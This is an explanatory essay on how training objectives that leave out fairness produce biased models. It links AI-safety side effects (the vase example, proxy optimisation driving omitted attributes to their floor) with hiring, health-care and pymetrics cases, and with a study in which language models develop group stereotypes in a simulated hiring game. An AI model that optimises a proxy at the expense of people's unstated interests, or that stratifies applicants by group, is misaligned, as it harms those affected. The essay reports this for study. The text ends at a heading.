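# Bias from fairness objectives left out of trained models, and the limits of listing every constraint

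## What does it mean to leave fairness out of an objective?

In machine learning, a computer fits a model to examples or experience instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. The fitting process minimizes or maximizes a number called the objective, which designers choose. They usually choose a measure close to the model's task, such as how often it wrongly predicts that a borrower will repay, and leave out many other things they care about. If they leave out equal treatment of men and women, or of racial groups, the model can treat those groups unequally even though nobody intended it.

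Researchers in algorithmic fairness and AI safety both have to work out what a designer should do about requirements that the objective does not contain. Fairness researchers start from decisions about loans, jobs and bail, while safety researchers start from machines that act and the damage they can do while carrying out their tasks exactly as specified.

### What an objective counts

In supervised learning the designer begins with examples that come with answers. For a hiring model each example is a past applicant: a set of features x from the application, and a label y for how the person turned out. The model f makes a guess f(x), and a loss function ℓ puts a cost on the guess, in the simplest case 0 if it matches the label and 1 if it does not. The objective is the average cost over all n examples:

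average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Training searches for the model that minimizes this average. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan define the same average over a whole population as the expected loss. They show that if the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake, the ideal solution is to predict success for everyone whose features make success more likely than not. The average reflects how many mistakes the model makes, but not who is affected by them.

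In reinforcement learning, an agent, meaning a program or robot that acts step by step, learns from a number it receives after each step, called the reward, rather than from correct answers. The objective is the sum of these rewards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds on a grid. In several of them, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Every world also has a second score, the performance function, which measures what the designers really want, including safe conduct. The agent never receives this score. Outside a test world, nobody has written down the performance function, and the designer has only an idea of the behaviour they hope to see.

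In both kinds of learning, the procedure compares candidates only by the objective. It will choose a candidate with a slightly better score even if that candidate is much worse in some respect that the objective does not count. *Learning by Design* (2021), a paper on the human choices in machine learning, notes that the learner might produce a model that conflicts with any goal or constraint missing from the objective. We can call such a missing goal or constraint an omitted dimension, meaning something people care about on which the objective does not depend.

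### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

Suppose, with the points that Leike and colleagues used, that the straight path takes five steps and the detour around the vase takes seven. The straight path earns 50 − 5 = 45 and the detour earns 50 − 7 = 43. If the owners of the room would give up ten points to keep the vase whole, the straight path is worth only 35 to them, and they would choose the detour. The robot's objective leaves out those ten points, so the robot takes the straight path for a gain of two. Amodei and colleagues describe such an objective as one that implicitly expresses indifference to the rest of the environment, and they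 warn that even a tiny advantage for the task could then lead to a major disruption.

The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the task did not require and the objective does not count. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because a room or a city already tends to reflect what people want, and disturbing it is more likely to make it worse than better.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further than indifference, claiming that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimisation will often push the others to extreme values. An Alignment Forum post, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, cautions that this is not obviously true. It probably holds when the system drives the variables in its objective to unusual levels, but the case is less clear when those variables only need to reach plausible values.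 Russell's qualifier "often" is therefore important, and optimisation may leave an omitted variable unharmed.

### The hiring model beside it

An employer with too many applications to read might train a model to predict which applicants will do well. The employer can't measure that directly, so it has to use something measurable, perhaps the ratings that managers gave to earlier recruits. These ratings are a proxy. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) defines a proxy as a concrete measurement chosen to approximate an idea that nobody can observe directly, and gives the example of a credit score used to approximate creditworthiness. The hiring model's objective is then its average error in predicting the ratings.

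That objective does not include sex or race. Both are protected attributes, characteristics on the basis of which the law or widely shared morality forbids unequal treatment. *Classification* lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the categories recognised by United States law. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, the statutes that protect these categories include the Civil Rights Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, and together cover hiring, lending and housing.

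*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) includes a drawing of what can happen when an objective leaves out fairness. Applicants belong to two groups, Circles and Triangles, and two different decision boundaries (the lines that separate predicted successes from predicted failures) have the same overall accuracy. One boundary is more accurate for Triangles than for Circles, while the other is equally accurate for both. An objective that consists only of overall accuracy scores the two boundaries equally, and an employer who looks only at that score can't tell them apart. The difference in accuracy between the groups, an example of what researchers call a group gap, is left out of this objective just as the vase was left out of the robot's. The drawing shows that this is possible but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

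A model can satisfy some kinds of fairness without being trained to do so. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained an ordinary model to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, with no fairness requirement. Its scores were nearly calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, where calibrated means that about 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7, for example, have the predicted outcome. The researchers explain this as a normal result of minimising error, as long as the model can detect group membership from the data. They also point out that even an ideal predictor will generally have different error rates for different groups when the outcome is more common in one of them. Whether leaving fairness out of an objective does harm therefore depends partly on which kind of fairness is meant.

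### Where the comparison is loose

Leike and colleagues describe side effects as effects unrelated to the agent's main objective. A robot that breaks a vase while delivering a box fits this description, because the delivery would be the same without the vase. A skewed set of hiring decisions hardly fits it. A hiring model produces a list of acceptances and rejections, and if the model is unfair, the unfairness is a pattern in that list. The list is the model's main effect, which the objective has graded for accuracy but not for fairness.

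When a robot breaks a vase, an inspector can also compare the room with how it was before the robot came in. But a rejected applicant had no job with the firm before the decision and has none afterwards, so an inspector who studies her case alone may find nothing wrong. The gap between groups appears only when someone compares their results.

Amodei and colleagues did not count fairness among the problems they address. In their introduction, they support the study of fairness, privacy, security and economic effects, then turn to "another class of problem", the accidents that a badly designed system causes.

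Alignment is the effort to make what an AI system does agree with what people value. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call a system misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. They count side effects as one kind of misalignment, and hold that problems of fairness and bias are "fundamentally alignment problems" too. For example, an employer wants a model that distinguishes between applicants on ability but not on gender or race, and the usual objective leaves out the requirement about gender and race.

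The claim is hard to dispute as a matter of classification, since it follows almost directly from so broad a definition. The definition also covers a case that the vase story does not. The owner of the room presumably wants the vase intact, but an employer may not care about fairness at all, in which case the model does exactly what the employer wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count everyone affected by the system's behaviour among the relevant humans, including the rejected applicants, so the model is misaligned even if the employer has no complaint.

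Nearly everyone would spare the vase, but people sincerely disagree about what equal treatment in hiring demands. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that any coherent measure of social welfare needs a collective judgement about which values to pursue, so some misalignment with some people's values is inevitable. Although they put the vase and the hiring model in the same category, a method that protects vases won't necessarily protect job applicants.

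They add that misspecification of this kind is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", because designers cannot think of every circumstance, they save effort on the ones they do think of, and known techniques cannot implement some goals. Failure of imagination explains the vase well, but it is a poor excuse for a hiring model that disadvantages women, because every employer has heard of sex discrimination. The designers of such a model more likely wanted to save effort or were not interested in fairness.

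### Data, target and missing term

A term missing from the objective is only one source of bias, and a fix for one source may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag show this with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses them more often in women. She collects more records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. Her co-worker, who is hiring laboratory technicians, trains a model on résumés and human ratings and finds that it predicts far fewer women than men to be suitable. He too collects many more samples from women, but the model's behaviour does not change.

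The heart-attack model was biased because its training data included too few women. Even plentiful data can be biased, because they record an unequal world. A model trained on past hiring decisions could repeat the discrimination in them, as *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (2017) points out, and the result would be no less harmful for being unintentional.

The fault in the technician model was its target. It used ratings to stand for ability, but the ratings disadvantaged women, and adding more ratings of the same kind repeated the error. A target can also disadvantage a group when it looks like a pure business choice. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes an employer who picks a target that serves the firm's interests but happens to exclude a protected group, although a different target would have served the firm at least as well and excluded fewer people.

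Bias from a missing fairness term can persist even when the data are balanced and the target is sound. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) nearly isolates this case. Its data had balanced groups and no correlation between group and label, yet accuracy differed between groups. In a test on recognising objects in photographs from households at four income levels, a model trained on all the groups together did worse on the poorest quarter than results from training on each group separately would suggest. As the title indicates, the gap comes from models' tendency to favour simple patterns, and the objective contained no term to counteract that gap.

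Designers can also widen a gap between groups by adding a goal. Suresh and Guttag cite research on training methods that protect the privacy of the people in the data. These methods reduce the influence of rare examples on the model, which then performs worse on under-represented groups. Suresh and Guttag call such cases learning bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies the term wherever design choices, including the objective, do not suit all subgroups equally well.

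Real systems mix these sources. Biased ratings, for instance, are both a poor target and a record of past discrimination. This is a problem for any remedy that changes only the objective, because a fairness requirement usually refers to the same labels as the loss. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that equalising error rates does no good if the errors are measured against an inadequate target.

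### Three remedies

A designer who accepts that the objective will be incomplete can list the constraints, writing each missing requirement as an explicit limit, for example on the difference between the rates at which the model selects men and women. The designer can also build a general safeguard against harms that nobody has named individually, such as an impact penalty, which lowers the reward when an action changes the world more than it needs to. A third option is to have the system learn the unstated requirements from people, much as a mover who is paid by the box understands that she still shouldn't break a vase.

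The choice between listing constraints and using a general safeguard already comes up in the vase example. A penalty for breaking the vase is easy to write, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every possible disruption, such as short-circuiting an electrical socket or damaging a wall. Leike and colleagues call the attempt to specify all such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle" and prefer a general heuristic against side effects. A general safeguard might also save work by carrying over from one task to the next, since knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot's job is cleaning or painting.

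Fairness researchers have mostly taken the opposite approach. They pick a statistic, such as the acceptance rate or the error rate, and require it to be equal across groups named beforehand. *Classification* mentions dozens of such criteria. This approach is natural for protected attributes, which legislators have already listed. An employer worried about a form of unequal treatment that no legislator has named is closer to the position of the robot's designer, who has to decide what to do about objects that are not yet in the room.

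## How does an objective that is silent about fairness produce a biased model?

An objective with no fairness term can produce a biased model without pushing it towards unequal treatment. If training compares models only by their average loss, it will allow unequal treatment whenever that lowers the average, and sometimes when the average stays the same. This can happen in at least five ways. A small group has little effect on the average. The target can be a poor measure of what the designer cares about. Other features can reveal a protected attribute that the designer has deleted. Models that fit the data equally well can differ in how they treat groups. And a program that learns only from its own choices may never collect the evidence that would correct an early mistake.

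### Small groups in the average

Suppose that 90 per cent of applicants belong to a majority group and 10 per cent to a minority, and that training can produce one of two rules for predicting who will do well. Rule M misjudges 5 per cent of the majority and 30 per cent of the minority, while Rule F misjudges 8 per cent of each group. For 1,000 applicants, the mistakes add up as follows.

| | Majority (900 people) | Minority (100 people) | Everyone (1,000 people) |
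|---|---|---|---|
| Rule M | 45 mistakes (5%) | 30 mistakes (30%) | 75 mistakes (7.5%) |
| Rule F | 72 mistakes (8%) | 8 mistakes (8%) | 80 mistakes (8%) |

Training picks M because its overall error rate is 7.5 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for F. M makes 27 fewer mistakes than F on the majority and 22 more on the minority, but the objective reflects only the net reduction of five. With groups of these sizes, a fall of one percentage point in the majority's error rate offsets a rise of nine points in the minority's.

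Which rule training picks depends on the majority's share of the data. If that share is p, rule M's overall error is 5p + 30(1 − p), or 30 − 25p per cent, which is below F's 8 per cent only when p is above 0.88. With equal numbers from each group, M would err 17.5 per cent of the time and training would pick F. Collecting ten times as many records in the original 90 to 10 mix would not change the choice, because the example already assumes that both rules' error rates are known exactly, and M's overall error is still lower.

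The two groups' interests conflict here only because the same rule has to apply to both. For example, a gap in employment history might predict poor work in one group but only reflect parental leave in the other. If the model could apply rule M to the majority and rule F to the minority, its overall error would be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3 per cent, lower than with either rule alone. To do this, it would need information about which group each person belongs to.

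A group's small size also harms it in a more familiar way, by leaving the learner with too few examples. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, cite a test of leading speech recognition systems, which made twice as many errors transcribing Black speakers as White ones. They think the likely cause was too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data. More recordings would help, as more records of women helped the heart-attack model described earlier. The two effects of group size usually occur together, and a gap in error rates between groups does not by itself show which one is responsible.

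### Cost in place of illness

The best-known case of bias in a deployed algorithm comes from American health care. Many health systems there run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so hospitals use a commercial risk score to decide which patients to consider. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such score, typical of an industry whose products affect millions of patients. They checked the records of Black and White patients with the same score for signs of uncontrolled illness, and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker.

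The developers trained the algorithm to predict what each patient would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on White patients who are just as ill. If one of two equally sick patients receives 70 per cent as much care as the other, a perfect predictor of cost will score her about 30 per cent lower. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that remedying the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5.

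*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the algorithm did its assigned job, predicting costs, equally well for Black and White patients. An auditor who compared the two groups' prediction errors would therefore have found little wrong, and training on equal numbers of Black and White patients would not have helped. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would also have approved cost as a reliable measure. An auditor can see the fault only by using a separate measure of illness.

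Changing the label reduced the bias. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was much fairer and more accurate. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also reports that they showed that a more direct measure of medical need improves both accuracy and equity. Making the algorithm fairer therefore did not make it less accurate, at least when accuracy means accuracy about illness. The original findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and Obermeyer and colleagues cautioned that they might not apply elsewhere.

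Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found the same pattern where they could check predictions against a laboratory result. They used an American health survey of about 18,000 adults from 2011 to 2018, which recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed each person with diabetes and included a blood test for everyone. They trained a model to predict only the doctor's diagnosis, using race, age and body mass index. Judged against the blood test and the diagnosis combined, the model's risk scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The researchers suspect that unequal access to doctors is part of the reason, because people who seldom see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed.

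### Deleting the protected attribute

An employer or bank that removes race and sex from its data to avoid discrimination may still get a biased model, because other features often carry the same information. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that Amazon used in 2016 to decide where to offer a free-delivery service. The software excluded some neighbourhoods with African American communities, even though it did not use customers' ethnicity.

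A careful designer might also delete postcode, which is an obvious clue to a person's group. But many weak clues combined can reveal the group as well as one strong clue can, which is known as redundant encoding. For example, with two groups of equal size, a yes-or-no feature that matches a person's group 60 per cent of the time predicts it only slightly better than a coin toss. A majority vote over 25 such features is right about 85 per cent of the time, and over 101 features about 98 per cent, provided the features are independent of one another within each group. Real features overlap, so combining them improves accuracy less than this. Still, no single feature would look suspicious to a designer checking them one at a time.

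A learner will combine clues to a person's group only if the group helps to predict the label, and when the label is biased against that group, it does. If managers have rated women below their ability, anything in an application that suggests the applicant is a woman will help predict the rating.

A model can also receive information about a protected attribute from another program. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank whose first system checks customers for money laundering and has a legal reason to consider nationality and place of birth. A second system uses the resulting risk score to set credit limits. Nationality therefore affects the credit limits, even if the second system's designers never handled a column for it.

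When the remaining features reveal little about the group, deletion does change the model, though not always for the better. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a diabetes model on age and body mass index alone, this time with the blood test included in the label. Such a model has to give everyone of the same age and body mass index the same risk, which is roughly the average over all racial groups:

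blind risk = (share of group 1 × risk in group 1) + (share of group 2 × risk in group 2) + …

For a group whose true risk is above that average, the estimate is too low. The researchers use 1.5 per cent as the risk above which patients typically benefit from screening. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the race-blind model estimates a risk of 1.15 per cent, so the patient would not be screened, although the actual rate among Asian patients with that score is close to 2 per cent. For a 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5, it estimates 1.9 per cent when the actual rate is 1.3 per cent, so the patient would have a test that is not worthwhile. Overall, nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients would miss a screening that should benefit them, and about 9 per cent of White patients would have one they would be better off without. A model that included race did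 not make these systematic errors.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may still be good reasons to leave race out, such as the danger of encouraging a belief in inherent biological differences between races. But leaving it out can make a model less accurate. In the two rules example, the error rate is 5.3 per cent if the model can tell the groups apart and 7.5 per cent if it cannot.

### Many models with the same score

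Rule M beats rule F by half a percentage point. Often there isn't even that much to choose between two models. Any rule ties with M on the objective if its error rates satisfy

0.9 × (majority error) + 0.1 × (minority error) = 7.5%

A rule that errs on 7.5 per cent of each group would do so, and its group gap is zero, compared with 25 points for M. If both rules are available, they tie, just as the two boundaries for Circles and Triangles did. Which one the employer gets will then depend on details that nobody regards as decisions about fairness, such as the order of the training examples or the random numbers used to start training.

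In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They showed that models differing only in their random starting point could score alike on such data but behave differently in tests of particular weaknesses. The paper predates the general use of large language models, but the idea applies to any model whose data do not fully determine what it learns.

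M and F can look equally accurate even if their overall error rates differ slightly. On a test set of 1,000 people, an error rate near 7.5 per cent has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so chance could easily reverse the order of the two models in a designer's report. The gap between the groups is much easier to see if the designer reports the error for each group. Even with only 100 minority applicants in the test set, M should make about 30 mistakes among them and F about eight. A designer who reports only the overall error rate will miss this difference.

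The algebra does not show that a fairer rule with the same score exists in a given case. The features may contain too little information about the minority to get its error below 30 per cent without doing more damage to the majority. To find out, a designer would have to train and compare more models, and has little reason to do so if nobody has asked.

### Learning from one's own choices

Each of these problems can arise in a fixed dataset. A system that learns from the results of its own decisions can also create a gap between groups that do not otherwise differ.

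Suppose a program fills one job after another and always picks from the group with the best success rate so far. It hires one person from group A, who fails, and one from group B, who succeeds. Group A's rate is now zero and will stay there unless the program hires from that group again. Group B's rate can fall but never reach zero, because it has one success on record. So the program never returns to group A, even if members of both groups would succeed nine times out of ten. Because the program only records outcomes for people it hires, its records can't show that passing over the others was a mistake.

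Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) proposed in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* that something like this happens to people too. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a test for large language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. They asked models to play a hiring consultant in an invented city. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It chose one applicant, then learned whether the hire had worked out, and earned a point if it had. The researchers did not tell the model that applicants from every group had a 90 per cent chance of success in every job.

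The 20 kinds of job fell into four classes, according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors, for example, rank high on both and janitors low on both. The researchers then measured how unevenly each group's hires spread over the four classes. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires in each class, their stratification index is the average, over groups and repeated games, of

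2 + (p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

A group whose hires are all in one class scores 2, a group split evenly between two classes scores 1, and a group spread evenly over all four classes scores 0. Fair random assignment scores about 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only about ten hires per game, so chance makes their distribution across classes uneven.

Human players in an earlier experiment with the same game scored 0.84. The leading models of each family averaged 1.39, with 30 games per model and prompt style. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 72B, as well as two models built for extended reasoning, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. o3 scored 1.83. Qwen came closest to the human level, with 0.89 when the researchers asked it to reason before answering. Within each family, newer and larger models stratified more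 than their predecessors. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are not direct evidence about later models.

The stereotypes seem to have come from chance events in each game, rather than from associations with the invented names in the models' training text. The group that ended up with the high-status jobs varied from game to game about as much as it did with human players. When the researchers gave models a single vacancy with no history, the answers combined over all the jobs showed almost no pattern. The models' parameters did not change while they played, and the record of earlier rounds was in the conversation.

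In this game, any way of filling the jobs yields 36 successes out of 40 on average, whether the resulting city is stratified or fair. The instruction to maximise successful hires therefore gives the player no reason to prefer one way over another, as in a tie between two models, and the player falls back on repeating whatever worked last time.

Wu and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Asking the model to reason first made only a small and often insignificant difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, did little either.
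- Cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent made models try more groups, since repeating a choice no longer paid off. GPT-4o's index rose again, to between 0.60 and 0.82, when the researchers used the success rates that it had itself estimated for each job.
- In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education cut the index by 0.70 on average. Hair colour and the shape of a tattoo cut it by 0.42.
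- Telling the model to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, sometimes helped.
- Paying a bonus for variety worked best. The bonus was 1 for the first hire from a group in a class of jobs, 1/2 for the next, then 1/3, and so on. Almost every model then scored below both the human players and random assignment, though Gemini remained biased.

The most effective remedy was to add the omitted dimension to the objective as a numerical bonus. But when the researchers secretly made each group suited to a different class of jobs, the bonus lowered the success rate because it penalised correct choices. The designer would need to know beforehand whether the groups really differ, which is what the player had to find out.

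A game with four names and no CVs is very different from real hiring, and the refugee task suggests that useful information about individuals weakens the effect. But even with more realistic candidates, a model that learns from its own selections can be slow to correct itself. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) simulated what would happen if the quality of applicants from one racial group changed. An ordinary supervised model adjusted much more quickly to changes among Asian and White applicants than among groups it rarely selected, because it was already selecting many Asian and White applicants. When applicants from a rarely selected group improve, the model gets little data that would show the improvement.

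### Four million job applications

These mechanisms are easier to tell apart in constructed examples than in deployed systems, for which outsiders rarely get the data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses an unusually large dataset from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. It covers 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

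Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. A new applicant gets a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". About 42 per cent of applications score below 0.5. The researchers treat these as rejections because a position attracts 2,404 applications on average, too many to read. They do not know what each employer did with the advice.

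They measured disparity with the "four-fifths" standard from American employment law, which counts a ratio of recommendation rates below 0.8 as adverse impact if the difference is statistically significant. For example, a model that recommends 60 per cent of White applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75, which is below the threshold. With all positions pooled, the recommendation rate was 58.3 per cent for White applicants and 52.5 per cent for Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.90, so there was no adverse impact.

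Bommasani and colleagues argue that a rule about individual employers should not be applied to pooled data, because a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could pass. Testing each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions they could test, and against Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. These positions received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7 per cent of those from Asian applicants. If these groups had been recommended at the same rate as the most-favoured group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have been recommended.

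The counts already correct for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions at once. Without that correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6 per cent of positions. But only 40 per cent of applicants reported their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did, so they expect their total to be an underestimate.

They also found that 10 per cent of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. If every decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, that figure would be about 3 per cent (0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418). Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison more carefully, using the positions' actual rejection rates. For every number of applications, they found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent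 had no success, but that is only about 21 people.

Part of the explanation is that applicants cannot replay the games for 330 days, so the same results go to one model after another. In addition, 42 of the models served more than one company. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models in a simulation, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants who applied within a plausible range of jobs would have to apply to 25, rather than the 10 that would be enough if rejections were independent, to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 per cent.

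Bommasani and colleagues contrasted their finding about repeated rejection with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms and rejections looked independent. The comparison is weaker than it seems because the experiment's designers made their résumés equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Someone poorly suited to a whole line of work will be rejected repeatedly, even by employers who decide separately. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality and acknowledge that this limits their finding.

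The pymetrics models are also not a clean case of an objective without fairness, because their disparities appeared despite some effort to prevent them. The company says it tries to remove bias from each model, and a study by external researchers, which the company funded, found that the seven models they inspected were trained with limits on adverse impact.

The score depends only on how an applicant plays the games. If the racial groups played alike, the models would recommend them at the same rate, so the gameplay must contain some information that varies with race. Redundant encoding relies on such information, but the same information might also be relevant to the job. The data cannot show whether the 50 or so employees in each role were a biased target, whether some groups were too small to affect the training, or whether another model would have done as well with a smaller gap between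 groups. The researchers also did not follow any model as it learned from its own hires.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, claims that the tools increase racial bias. The paper does not establish this, since nobody knows how the same applicants would have fared without the tools.

### Bias or a real difference?

An employer could argue that the model has detected a real difference in how well the groups would perform. Gaps in decisions do sometimes reflect real differences. In the diabetes survey, an accurate model that uses race puts 93 per cent of Asian patients and 76 per cent of White patients above the screening threshold, and the blood tests confirm the difference in risk. The four-fifths rule measures only the gap in recommendation rates, which could result from either a real difference or a biased model.

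To tell bias from a real difference between groups, someone has to measure the outcome independently of the process that may be biased. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because the patients' records contained signs of illness as well as costs. A difference in health needs could explain why two groups have different scores, but not why Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. For speech recognition, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that they would not expect transcription to be much harder for speakers of one race than another, so the difference in error rates is good evidence of a fault. In the hiring game, the researchers had made the groups equal.

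The equivalent test for a hiring tool would compare the later job performance of people with the same score. If Black employees with a score of 0.6 perform better than White employees with 0.6, the score understates their ability. If they perform equally well, that supports the employer's explanation, but only if the measure of performance is sound. Managers' ratings can't serve as that measure if the managers are biased, just as a doctor's diagnosis couldn't replace the blood test.

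The test would also need outcomes for people below the threshold, whom employers rarely hire. An employer could get them by advancing a small random sample of applicants whom the model did not recommend. This has a drawback in the short run, but it would also let the employer learn about a group that it had stopped hiring.

Training more models on the same data would show whether the employer needs a gap this large. If one of them predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap, the employer does not need the larger one, even if the groups differ to some extent. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not say whether a less discriminatory alternative was available at similar cost. Under American law, adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation, but it is not necessarily illegal.

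## How much harm can one omitted dimension do?

In the two-rule example, training selects a rule with a gap of 25 percentage points between the groups because it lowers the overall error rate by half a point. The harm is limited because training has only two rules to choose from. A more powerful optimiser with more options could do much more harm to an omitted dimension. How much more depends mainly on whether that dimension competes with the proxy for resources and how low it can fall.

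*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves in a mathematical model that, under some conditions, optimising an incomplete objective for long enough always leaves people worse off, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large.

### Fixed resources

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people value. Utility, U(s), rises when any attribute rises. A resource limit, written here as R(s) ≤ 0, rules out states in which too many attributes are high at once. R also rises with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute k has a minimum value, b_k.

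The designer cannot describe everything, so they give the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those J. The other attributes are the omitted dimensions. The robot gradually changes the world, within the resource limit, so that the proxy either reaches its maximum or grows without bound. The model includes no other assumptions about how the robot works.

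Theorem 1 concerns a robot whose changes eventually settle at some final state s*. In that state, every omitted attribute is at its floor:

s*_k = b_k for every omitted attribute k

To prove this, suppose the world settled with an omitted attribute above its floor. The robot could lower that attribute slightly, freeing some resources, and use them to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the world could not have settled there.

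Russell's claim that optimisation often pushes omitted variables to extreme values is provably true in this model because the resource limit links all the attributes. Theorem 1 does not show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it may not even be suboptimal. If the floor is comfortable, people may be better off than when the robot started.

### Four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the sum A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the attributes must satisfy

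A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only A and B in the proxy.

To work the example by hand, suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose also that it always uses all its resources and keeps A equal to B and C equal to D.

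| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Utility (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well for the first half of the steps and even leads the system through (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state the resource limit allows. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls, so a designer who watches only the proxy wouldn't notice the change. The last step has the worst trade-off, because it removes all the remaining diversity and well-being, one unit of each, for an extra 0.07 of revenue and 0.07 of engagement.

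Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (rise in U per unit of s_i) ÷ (rise in R per unit of s_i)

Sensitivity measures how much utility people gain for the resources spent on an attribute. In this example it equals 1/(2s_i). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for well-being, so moving resources to revenue helps. At (5, 5, 5, 5) every attribute has a sensitivity of 0.1, and further moves do harm. A and B were the right attributes to put in the proxy at first, but they stopped being so once optimizing the proxy had raised them enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, a designer can avoid the decline by updating the proxy as the world changes.

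The same arithmetic gives the final utility for different numbers of omitted attributes. If the proxy is the sum of J attributes, the robot divides the resources equally among them and utility ends at 10√J, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. A proxy that omits only well-being ends at 17.3, which is 2.7 below the best possible result but still above the starting utility of 16, so omitting one dimension does only modest harm in this example when the floor is 0.

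### When the loss has no limit

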